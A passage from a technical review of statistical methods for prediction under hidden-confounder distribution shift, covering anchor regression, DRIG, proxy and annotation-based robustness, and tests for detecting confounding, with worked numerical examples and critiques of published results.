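The causal slope would have errors of 2 and 10 in the last two columns. The first matches the error of the most cautious anchor solution, but the causal slope gives no protection against this shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues likewise found, in a simulation where the hidden confounder shifted, that the causal effect predicted worse than least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

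### An invalid instrument with the right answer

As γ grows, anchor regression approaches the instrumental variable estimate used in economics. An instrument influences X but has no link to U and no effect on Y except through X. If A is an instrument, the causal effect of X is the covariance of A and Y divided by the covariance of A and X.

In the example, A is an invalid instrument because it acts on U. When A rises by one unit, X rises by one and Y rises by two, one through X and one from U's direct effect on Y. The ratio of the change in Y to the change in X is 2, twice the causal effect, so an analyst who took A for a valid instrument would overestimate the effect of interventions on X. But a slope of 2 also cancels U from the residual, so it is the right slope for predicting Y when U may shift a lot.

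The same procedure gives different slopes depending on where A enters the system.

| What A acts on | Limiting slope | Shifts it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| X directly, not U | 1 (the causal slope) | Shifts in X that leave U alone |
| U only | 2 | Shifts in U |
| Both, by equal amounts | 1.5 | Shifts that move both by equal amounts |

The analyst doesn't need to know which row applies, provided that future shifts affect the same variables as past ones. Otherwise, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if the source hospitals differ only in a treatment policy that moves X, a large γ gives the causal slope, and a later shift in U causes the full error of 10.

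Two anchors can also conflict. If one moves U and the other moves X, no single slope removes both anchors' effects from the residual, and the worst-case error grows without limit as γ does. With a second feature, a pair of slopes might cancel both effects. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that complete cancellation is usually possible when there are at least as many features as anchors.

### Choosing γ for bicycle rentals

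The theorem takes the strength of the shift as given. If all the variables are Gaussian and A is one-dimensional, one can choose γ by deciding which quantile of the mean squared error, taken across values of A, to minimise. Anchor regression minimises that quantile when γ equals the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is about 2.7 for the 90% quantile and 3.8 for the 95% quantile.

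Rothenhäusler and colleagues tried this on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They predicted rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and used the date as the anchor. Rentals vary a great deal between days for unrecorded reasons other than the weather, and these reasons correspond to U. They trained on four consecutive blocks of the data and tested on the fifth.

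A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90% quantile of the daily errors, about 10% below that of least squares. Larger values of γ helped on the days with the largest errors and slightly increased the errors on easy days, as the theory predicts. γ appears to have been chosen on the same held-out blocks used to measure the improvement, so the 10% figure probably overstates it a little. For practical use, the paper recommends cross-validation that keeps each day entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. This still assumes that future days will differ from past days much as past days differ from one another.

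### Sources that differ in the spread of U

Anchor regression uses only differences in averages. Suppose U has mean zero at two source hospitals, but its variance is 1 at the first and 3 at the second. The average residual is zero at both, so the domain index predicts no part of the residual, and anchor regression gives the least-squares slope for every γ. It does not use the evidence from these hospitals that the variance of U can change.

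Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use this information. Their method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), minimises

(smallest error among the sources) + γ × (average amount by which the sources exceed it)

The average may give the sources different weights. With equal weights, the objective in the two-hospital example is

1 + (1 − k)²(1 + γ) + k²

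so γ = 1 gives least squares on the pooled data, γ = 8 gives a slope of 1.9, and the slope approaches 2 as γ grows. The name refers to what happens in this limit: the gradient of the error, averaged over the sources, equals its gradient in the source with the smallest error.

If the sources differ only in their means, DRIG and anchor regression are the same. Shen and colleagues prove that if the variances also differ, DRIG protects against shifts in strictly more directions than anchor regression does. The shifts may act on the features, the outcome or hidden variables. The basic theory assumes that one source has the smallest variation in every direction, as the first hospital does here. Shen and colleagues applied the method to simulated, single-cell and intensive-care data, and extended it to use target samples when these become available.

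### Anchors seen through noisy proxies

Often U itself shifts, and the analyst has only a noisy proxy W. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) examine what anchor regression guarantees when W replaces the anchor. Unlike the bridge method, this approach requires the proxy only in the training data.

The answer depends on the reliability ρ, the share of the proxy's variance that comes from U. Suppose U has variance one in the source. If we could use U as the anchor, the guarantee would cover every target where the mean square of U is at most γ. With W, it covers only those where the mean square is at most

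1 + (γ − 1)ρ

Noise in the proxy makes the residual look less dependent on U than it is, so the penalty is too weak. If γ = 9 and a quarter of the proxy's variance comes from U, the guarantee extends to a mean square of 3 instead of 9, and the slope in the linear example is 1.75 instead of 1.9.

#### Why one proxy is not enough

If we knew ρ, we could raise γ to compensate, but we cannot identify ρ from one proxy. Oberst and colleagues give an example in which X, Y and W each have variance 9, with covariances of 3 between X and Y, 1 between X and W, and 2 between Y and W. These values are consistent with any reliability ρ from 0.06 to 1. If we want protection against shifts that raise the mean square of U to as much as six times its source value, their formulas give a slope of 0.43 when ρ = 1 and 1.18 when ρ = 0.06. The causal effect is 0.31 in the first case and −0.10 in the second, so even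 its sign is uncertain.

The slope for unlimited shifts, however, is the covariance of W and Y divided by the covariance of W and X, which is 2 whatever the proxy's reliability. One proxy therefore identifies the predictor for unlimited shifts, which is the most conservative, but not the predictor for a shift of a given finite size, which is usually more useful.

With several hidden variables, a larger γ may not correct the set of shifts, even if the noise levels are known. A proxy may measure one variable well and another badly, which gives the set the wrong shape as well as the wrong size. Oberst and colleagues simulated a case where one hidden variable affects the causes of Y, a second affects its effects, and the proxies measure the second much less precisely. With a single noisy measurement of both, the effects of Y appeared more stable than they were, and the method gave them too much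 weight.

#### What a second proxy adds

A second proxy Z, with its own independent noise, solves the problem. The penalty with one proxy is

E[RW]² / E[W²]

The noise in W does not affect the numerator, on average, but it inflates the denominator. With two proxies, the penalty becomes

E[RW] E[RZ] / E[WZ]

If W and Z each equal U plus independent noise, the errors average out and E[WZ] equals E[U²], the same value we would get by observing U. Oberst and colleagues prove that this restores the full guarantee.

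Both proxies must respond to every direction in which the hidden variables can move. If W measures only income and Z only education, neither can be used to estimate how noisy the other is. The proxies' errors must also be independent. Two answers from the same questionnaire could share an error, which would remain in E[WZ] and make the penalty too weak again.

#### Pollution in unseen seasons

Oberst and colleagues tested these estimators on hourly pollution readings from five Chinese cities. For each of the 20 combinations of city and season, they trained on the other three seasons and predicted pollution from weather data, using temperature as a proxy that was available only in training. They set the strength of the penalty by holding out each training season in turn. In 11 of the 20 cases, the resulting penalty was zero, which makes the estimator least squares.

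In the other nine, the average squared error fell only 1%, from 0.537 with least squares to 0.531 with the temperature penalty. The penalty improved the prediction in six of the nine, and in the worst case it raised the error by only 0.006. A targeted version, which also uses the mean and variance of temperature in the held-out season, lowered the average error to 0.525, 2% below least squares, and improved the prediction in eight of the nine.

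The experiment is a weak test of whether a second proxy helps. The two noisy proxies were copies of temperature with added noise, and temperature still accounted for 90% of the variance in each. The average error was 0.531 with either one proxy or two, as we would expect when there is so little noise to correct.

### Asking people what is missing

All these methods need a measured anchor or proxy. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) start from a dataset without one and ask people to suggest one. Their motivating example is a model that learns to predict heart disease from obesity and is then used at a rehabilitation centre with many former smokers, who tend to weigh less but have a high risk of heart disease. Someone who reads the record of an underweight patient with heart disease may guess that the patient smoked.

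Annotators see both the features X and the outcome of each training case, and describe in their own words what else might explain the outcome. Software turns the descriptions into vectors, with similar explanations close together. The final model uses only X, so nobody has to annotate new cases.

#### The set of subpopulations

Srivastava and colleagues protect against every target that could be a subpopulation making up at least a fraction α of the source. In the binary example, group 1 is nine times as common in the target as in the source, so α must be 1/9 or less to cover that target. Every covered target satisfies positivity, because a group that is absent from the source cannot appear in any subpopulation of it.

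It matters which variables an adversary can use to choose the subpopulation. If the choice can depend on the outcome, the worst subpopulation consists of the cases that the model gets wrong, and no useful predictor does well on it. If the choice can depend only on X, the method assumes that p(Y | X) is stable, which fails under latent shift. Srivastava and colleagues let the choice depend on X and U. Their objective, UV-DRO, averages the loss within each combination of X and U, then averages the results over the worst fraction α of combinations. This allows more shifts than latent shift requires, because the distribution of X given U may change too.

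With free-text annotations, few cases share exactly the same X and annotation. The method therefore assumes that the average loss changes smoothly with both, and it looks for neighbourhoods of similar cases with high losses. The annotations don't have to name the true U, as long as distances between annotations roughly match distances between values of U.

Annotators have to see the outcome as well as the features. In a simulation, Srivastava and colleagues predicted pregnancy from a patient's own report and a noisier clinical measurement, with 80% of the test patients lying in their reports. UV-DRO learned to rely on the clinical measurement if the training data included a guess, made from the features and the outcome, about whether each patient had lied. A guess made from the features alone gave no improvement because it added no information beyond the features.

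#### Digits and police stops

The first experiment with real annotators used 4,000 images of handwritten digits. One in ten was upside down and another one in ten was partly erased, while every test image was upside down. The annotators had to say how they thought each image had been transformed, without being told which transformations were possible.

The second used records of police stops in New York City from 2003 to 2014. The task was to use 27 possible observations by the officer, such as "furtive movements", to predict whether a stop led to an arrest. The hidden variable was location. Of the training stops, 80% were in Manhattan and 20% in Brooklyn, while all the test stops were in Brooklyn. The annotators explained why they thought the person had been stopped and then arrested or released.

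| Training method | Accuracy on upside-down digits | Accuracy on Brooklyn stops |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43% | 60.5% |
| Robust training without annotations | 41–43% | No better than ERM |
| UV-DRO with annotations | 48% | 62% |
| UV-DRO with shuffled annotations | 42% | No better than ERM |
| UV-DRO with the true hidden variable | 52% | Almost 4 points above ERM |

The shuffled annotations show that the gain comes from the content of the annotations and not from the new objective alone. The digit task is an easy case, though, because people could see the hidden variable in the image. A patient's unrecorded income would be much harder to guess from their file.

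The police data are closer to that situation but provide weaker evidence. Srivastava and colleagues tested how well a model could predict the location of a stop. Its accuracy was 61.3% using the officer's observations alone, 64.8% with the annotations' words added, and 65.9% with the arrest outcome added instead. The annotators knew the outcome, so their words may have carried little additional information about location.

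### Directions never seen in training

Anchor regression and DRIG protect against larger versions of shifts that the sources already contain. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study robustness to shifts in new directions. They consider linear models with hidden confounding in which the shifts act on the features and the distribution of U stays fixed. Their results therefore do not cover latent shift, but they show what kind of guarantee is still possible when the training data cannot determine the worst-case error.

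In their model, the error that a shift adds depends on the difference between the predictor's coefficients and the causal ones. Suppose there are two features, and only the first shifts between the sources. Those shifts reveal the first feature's causal effect, but the second's remains unknown because its correlation with Y could come from the feature itself or from U. Many models therefore fit the source data, and each implies a different worst-case error in the target.

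Kostin and colleagues therefore take the maximum twice, over the possible shifts and over all the models that fit the sources. They call the result the worst-case robust risk. It is infinite unless the analyst limits the size of the causal effects, so they assume an upper limit. If c is the largest effect that this limit allows for the second feature, β₂ is the predictor's coefficient on it, and the new shift has mean square γ′, the shift adds

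γ′(c + |β₂|)²

to the error. The worst case is a causal effect of size c with the opposite sign to β₂. Even a predictor with β₂ = 0 suffers γ′c², and no method can avoid that part.

#### When to ignore a feature

A numerical example shows how the best coefficient changes. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance one, least squares gives the second feature a coefficient of 0.5, and c = 1. The best coefficient is then

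(0.5 − γ′) / (1 + γ′)

as long as this is positive, and zero otherwise. A new shift with γ′ = 0.2 halves the coefficient to 0.25, and from γ′ = 0.5 onwards the best predictor ignores the second feature. Ignoring it adds 0.25 to the error in the source, which is the price of the protection.

Kostin and colleagues prove the general version, that beyond some strength of the new shifts, the optimal predictor gives no weight to the directions in which they occur. Anchor regression is optimal in the limit of very small new shifts. Under larger ones, its worst-case error grows faster than the best achievable error because it still gives weight to those directions. If the target differs from the sources only in new directions, anchor regression's error grows at the same rate as that of ordinary least squares.

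#### Gene knockouts

They tested this on single-cell data from experiments that switch off individual genes. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been switched off. The test data mixed this knockout with knockouts of the other two predictor genes in varying proportions.

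When the test data contained only the knockout seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG did best. As the share of new knockouts grew, they fell further behind the predictor that minimises the worst-case robust risk. The ranking of the methods therefore depended on whether the shifts were new, which an analyst would not know in advance.

The approach needs two inputs that source data cannot supply: the limit on the causal effects and the strength of the new shifts. A careless choice of either can make the predictor discard a useful feature. For latent shift, an analyst would also have to allow for models in which the distribution of U changes, and the causal coefficients would no longer be the safe reference point.

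### What the guarantees cost

The experiments only partly show how much accuracy each method loses on the training distribution. The bicycle and pollution studies found small losses, but measured them on held-out periods instead. The accuracies for digits and police stops come from the shifted test sets, so they show how much the annotations helped under shift but not how much accuracy they lost on the original mix. In the gene data, preparing for new knockouts reduced accuracy somewhat when there were none.

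In the linear example, protecting against shifts in U up to a mean square of 3 raises the source error by 8% relative to least squares. Protecting up to a mean square of 9 raises it by 21%, and unlimited protection raises it by 33%. Unlimited protection adds little benefit over protection up to 9 unless larger mean squares are plausible.

Whether the higher error on the source distribution is worth accepting depends on how likely the shift is, which does not enter the worst-case criterion. Suppose U will either keep its source distribution or shift to a mean square of 9. Compared with least squares, a slope of 1.9 raises the error by 0.32 in the first case and lowers it by 1.6 in the second. It has the lower expected error if the probability of the shift is more than one in six.

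## Recognising a hidden-confounder shift in real data

Most of the methods so far assume that the analyst knows what kind of shift to expect. But an analyst may know only that p(Y | X) differs between two hospitals and have to find out why. Data on X and Y from both hospitals are not enough to determine the cause.

### Three explanations for the same change

Butler and colleagues distinguish a changed mechanism, a shifted confounder and selection. If X and Y each take only a few values, and every combination that occurs at Q also occurs at P, any of the three can explain any difference between the hospitals' joint distributions of X and Y. A changed mechanism explains it if there is no confounder and p(X) and p(Y | X) both differ. A shifted confounder explains it if U has one value for each combination of x and y, so that only the distribution of U differs. Selection explains it if Q serves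 the same population as P but admits patients with probability proportional to q(x, y)/p(x, y). To choose between these explanations, the analyst needs other variables, other domains or knowledge of how the hospitals work.

One of Butler and colleagues' case studies shows how another variable can help. A model predicts whether a patient's dementia will become severe within two years, using a biomarker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. Both inputs depend on how far neurodegeneration has advanced, which nobody observes. Some clinics prescribe the drug only for advanced symptoms, and others at the first signs.

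Suppose the first clinic gives the drug to 80% of patients with advanced neurodegeneration and 5% of the others. Dementia becomes severe within two years in 70% of advanced patients and 10% of the others, with or without the drug. At the second clinic, patients on the drug have about half the risk of those at the first. These invented figures give two possible reasons:

| | First clinic | Second clinic, if it also treats 60% of early cases | Second clinic, if fewer patients are advanced |
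|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced neurodegeneration | 30% | 30% | 3.4% |
| Patients on the drug | 27.5% | 66% | 7.6% |
| Severe dementia among patients on the drug | 62% | 32% | 32% |

If the biomarker depends on neurodegeneration in the same way at both clinics, its distribution changes only in the last column. The prescription rate provides another check. If prescribing had stayed the same, a rate of 66% would mean 81% of patients were advanced. If the biomarker instead indicated a share of 30%, the analyst could conclude that prescribing had changed.

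The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. When prescribing policies differ, Butler and colleagues recommend leaving the drug out of the model, or reweighting if data from the new clinic are available. Leaving the drug out would not be enough if the mix of patients had changed, because the risk at a given biomarker level would also change. For selection, they suggest weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of admission, but this requires data on people the hospital did not admit.

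### Testing for hidden confounding with several domains

With labelled data from many hospitals, an analyst can also check which relationships change together. The tests below rely on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that a change in one mechanism carries no information about changes in another. A hidden confounder can make the observed relationships change together even when the true mechanisms change independently.

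Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, turn this idea into a test. They study treatment effects, so X is a treatment, and Z stands for the observed common causes of X and Y. The procedure is as follows:

1. In each domain, regress X on Z, and regress Y on X and Z.
2. Across domains, calculate the covariance between each coefficient from the first regression and each coefficient from the second. Combine these into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.
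3. Resample the patients many times, and each time randomly reassign the first set of coefficients to different domains. This shows how large the number would be if the two regressions varied independently.
4. Reject independence if the original number is larger than 95% of the reshuffled ones.

#### What a rejection means

The linear example from section 2 shows what the test detects. Let X = U + noise and Y = X + U + noise, where U and both noise terms have variance one. At a given hospital, U has mean m and a local policy adds c to X. Since there are no other covariates, the first regression gives only the mean of X, which is m + c. The regression of Y on X has a slope of 1.5 at every hospital and an intercept of (m − c)/2.

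As the mean of X increases, the intercept rises if the hospitals differ only in m and falls if they differ only in c. The test can reject independence in both cases, so it detects confounding but does not show whether the confounder has shifted. An analyst who knew that U raises both X and Y could tell the two cases apart by the sign of the covariance, but squaring the covariances removes the sign.

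If the hospitals differ in both m and c, the two effects partly cancel. When m and c are independent and equally variable, the covariance is zero and the test cannot detect the confounding. If m and c are also normally distributed, their sum and difference are fully independent. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that hidden confounding always produces dependence in a class of linear Gaussian models, but this case is an exception. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation is plausible because real hospitals differ in both their patients and their policies.

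The test can also reject when there is no hidden confounder. Hospitals in wealthy areas might be better both at controlling blood sugar and at preventing complications, so the two mechanisms would vary together. Karlsson and Krijthe therefore describe a rejection as evidence against the joint assumption of no hidden confounding and independent mechanisms.

A badly chosen regression model has a similar effect. Suppose Y = X² + noise, with X normally distributed, and the analyst fits a straight line. The slope at each hospital is twice the mean of X there, so the slope and the mean look strongly dependent. In simulations where the true relationships were quadratic, linear models raised the false-positive rate. Models that included the quadratic terms kept it below 5%, but the test lost power as the models became more flexible.

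The test also needs enough domains. With three hospitals there are only six ways to match the two sets of coefficients, so even a perfect match would occur by chance at least one time in six.

A simpler alternative is to test whether p(Y | X, Z) is the same in every domain. In Karlsson and Krijthe's simulations, this test had the most power when there were few domains, but it gave false positives when the domain affected the outcome directly. It is therefore useful to an analyst who already believes that only U can shift, but the analyst cannot use it to check that belief.

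#### Pairs of patients and sparse changes

*Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) earlier proposed a test that compares two patients from the same hospital. Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of patients at half of the hospitals and 90% at the others, with the risks from the binary example. A patient with X = 1 then has a risk of 84% if a second, randomly chosen patient at the same hospital also has X = 1, and 68% if the second has X = 0. The risks differ because the second patient's features give information about the hospital's mix of groups.

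Each hospital contributes one pair to each test, so the effective sample size is the number of hospitals. To increase power, Karlsson and Krijthe repeat the test with new pairs and combine the results as if the tests were independent. But every repetition uses the same hospitals, so a chance association between their mechanisms would recur each time. This could cause false alarms when there are few hospitals.

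They argue that if treatment assignment varies and the test does not reject, there must be no hidden confounder. That conclusion is too strong for a finite sample, because there may be too few hospitals to detect confounding. It also depends on an assumption that rules out cancellations like the one above.

Mameche, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2024), in *Identifying Confounding from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, look at where changes occur instead of how large they are. For example, p(X) might differ from its usual form at two of ten hospitals, and p(Y | X) at the same two. If the changes were independent, the chance of this overlap would be 1 in 45. Their method compares the overlap with the amount expected by chance. It can detect a change in the spread of U, which the regression test above misses if the mean of X stays the same.

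The method requires sparse changes: each mechanism must be the same in most pairs of domains. This suits experiments that alter one gene at a time better than hospitals, which may all differ slightly in many ways. The method also assumes that a shift in U changes the observed distribution of every variable U affects. Mameche and colleagues describe a linear exception, in which changing the variance of U supposedly leaves the slope of Y on X unchanged, but their formula omits a term. The exception would cover the coefficients in section 2, where the slope in fact rises from 1.5 to 1.9 as the variance of U rises from 1 to 9.

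Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, also measure how strong the confounding is. In one set of their simulations, their method found all the confounding with 200 or more cases, but about 36% of its detections were false, whether it had 100 cases or 500.

### How common are these shifts in tabular data?

Reddy and colleagues looked for hidden-confounder shifts in eight datasets from a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). They estimated the mutual information between the domain index E and the other variables. Mutual information is zero if the corresponding distribution is the same in every domain. The last column of the table is calculated from the first three.

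| Dataset | Change in p(X) | Change in p(Y) | Change in p(X \| Y) | Change in p(Y \| X), reported | Change in p(Y \| X), implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 0.097 | 0.068 | 0.107 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.108 | 0.030 | 0.126 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.168 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public health coverage | 0.222 | 0.412 | 0.231 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.114 | 0.019 | 0.117 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
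| Diabetes | 0.022 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.037 | 0.183 | 0.090 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 0.306 | 0.260 | 0.293 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The reported changes in p(Y | X) cannot all be right. The outcomes are yes-or-no variables, whose mutual information with anything else is at most 1 bit, and seven of the eight values are well above that. The implied values come from the identity

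I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

These values are possible, but they depend on three other estimates that may also be inaccurate. If they are roughly right, p(Y | X) changes substantially for public health coverage and hypertension, but very little for unemployment.

Reddy and colleagues found that all four measures were significantly above zero and took this as a sign of hidden-confounder shift. However, the simplest estimates of mutual information tend to be too high, as Mameche and colleagues point out, so even independent variables can give a positive result. Shuffling the domain labels and estimating again would give a better baseline than zero.

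Even if all four distributions change, the cause may not be a confounder. For instance, food-stamp eligibility rules vary between US states, so p(Y | X) could change even if the households were the same. We could include the rules in U, but a target state with unique rules would then violate positivity.

### Causal features against all features

Reddy and colleagues want to explain a result by Nastl and Hardt (2024), who compared predictors on 16 tabular datasets. Some predictors used a conservative set of causal features, some used a larger set of arguably causal features, and some used all the available features. Reddy and colleagues report that the predictors with all the features did at least as well as the others in both the source and target domains.

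Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison with five training methods. XGBoost and the standard neural network use ordinary ERM. Group DRO minimises the worst loss among groups, IRM is designed to learn features that support the same classifier in every domain, and V-REx penalises differences in loss between domains. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, as each feature set grows.

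| Method | Causal to arguably causal, source | Causal to arguably causal, target | Arguably causal to all, source | Arguably causal to all, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +3.6 | +6.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Neural network | +1.4 | +4.1 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Group DRO | +2.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | −1.2 |
| IRM | +0.3 | +1.8 | +3.0 | +1.9 |
| V-REx | +7.9 | +6.9 | −2.6 | −0.5 |

A hidden-confounder shift could explain the first step, from the causal to the arguably causal features. If the causal set leaves out a variable whose distribution shifts, adding that variable should help more in the target than in the source. Adding the arguably causal features does help more in the target for four of the five methods. For XGBoost, it raises accuracy from 81.2% to 84.8% in the source and from 69.9% to 76.7% in the target.

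The second step gives much less support to the idea that non-causal proxies for U improve prediction under shift. Only XGBoost and IRM gain accuracy in the target, and both gain slightly more in the source. These averages cover five randomly chosen training settings per method, so small differences may be due to chance.

Other explanations don't involve hidden confounding. Suppose Y = X + V + noise, where V is a measured cause, independent of X, that the conservative set omits. If V and the noise each have variance one, adding V halves the squared error in both domains, even if neither the distribution of V nor p(Y | X) changes. Effects of the outcome can also improve prediction if their relation to it is stable. Reddy and colleagues found few such effects in these datasets, so they are unlikely to be the main reason.

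As further evidence, they measure how much information a model's features carry about the outcome within each domain. For XGBoost, this measure increased in 89% of the comparisons where accuracy improved. But adding features cannot reduce the information available about the outcome, so an increase is weak evidence about why accuracy improved. Hidden-confounder shift is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's result, but the evidence does not rule out other explanations. A stronger test would be to measure a suspected confounder, vary its distribution, and check whether the advantage of the larger feature sets grows with the shift.

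### Measuring the missing variable

The most direct remedy is to record the variable that the model lacks. Reddy and colleagues cite the WhyShift study (Liu et al., 2023), which recommends collecting features that make p(Y | X) more stable across domains. In Reddy and colleagues' own simulations, using more proxies for U reduced prediction error.

Reddy and colleagues also claim to prove that adding an informative proxy always reduces the change in p(Y | X), but this can be false when two hidden variables offset each other. Suppose patients with the same features have a risk of 10%, plus 20 percentage points if they have a low income and another 20 if they smoke. Income and smoking are independent. At hospital P, 20% of patients have low incomes and 80% smoke, and at hospital Q the shares are reversed. The average risk is 30% at both hospitals, so a model without either variable is correct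 on average.

| | Predicted from P | True risk at Q |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, income unknown | 30% | 30% |
| Low income | 46% | 34% |
| Higher income | 26% | 14% |

If the analyst adds only income, the model overestimates the risk for every patient at Q by 12 points, and its squared error rises. The same would happen with a proxy that tracks income closely, such as region.

If there is no proxy, summaries of X in each domain may help. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation of Simpson's paradox, adding the mean, standard deviation and quantiles of X in each domain corrected the sign of the slope. This requires no outcomes from the target, but it works only if the target differs from the sources for the same reason that the sources differ from one another.

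In the earlier linear example, suppose the source hospitals differ only in the mean of U. A regression on X and the hospital mean of X then predicts 1.5X plus half that mean. This prediction is also correct at a new hospital with a different mean of U. But if a new policy raises X by c and leaves U at mean zero, the correct prediction is 1.5X − c/2, while the model predicts 1.5X + c/2. Its error is c, twice the error of predicting 1.5X without the correction.

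Outside knowledge can suggest what to measure. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to list possible hidden confounders for several datasets. For the food stamp dataset, one suggestion was state economic policy, which could affect both household income and food stamp use. Like the human annotations in section 7, such a list gives the analyst hypotheses to check, but it doesn't show that any of the suggested variables has shifted.

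### An order of checks

An analyst who suspects a hidden-confounder shift can work through four questions:

1. Which variable might have shifted, and does it affect both the features and the outcome? People who know the hospitals can also say whether treatment policies, equipment or admission rules differ.
2. Which proxy for this variable do both domains record, and do they measure it in the same way? A correlation with the outcome is not enough, as the age proxy in the chest X-ray experiment suggests.
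3. Does the proxy's distribution differ between the domains? If so, an estimate of the target's group shares from the proxy should agree with one from the features, as in the dementia example. With several sources, the singular-value diagnostic can show whether they differ enough for a bridge.
4. Do a few labelled cases from the target contradict the adapted model?

For image models, one possible way to answer the first question is with an attribution map, which is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods on classifiers of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a watermark. In another, half of the pictures of each animal had one, and in a third, none did.

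The classifier trained on the first set relied on the watermark, since its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. But the maps highlighted watermarks in the test pictures whichever set the classifier was trained on. Testing the model on data without the suspected association, as Clark and colleagues did, is more informative than looking at the maps.

Answering the fourth question may require few labels when the models disagree strongly. In the binary example, the source model predicts complications in about 10 of every 20 target patients with X = 1, and the adapted model predicts them in about 18. Smaller errors require more labels to detect. When the proxy depended directly on X in section 6, the bridge predicted 0.79 instead of 0.88, and detecting that difference reliably would take more than a hundred labelled patients with X = 1.

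The labelled cases also need to cover different values of x, because the label-shift correction in section 2 was nearly right at X = 1 but more than 20 points too high at X = 0. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024), which proposes a method for text, warns that such methods do not replace collecting target data when the stakes are high and even a small loss of accuracy matters.
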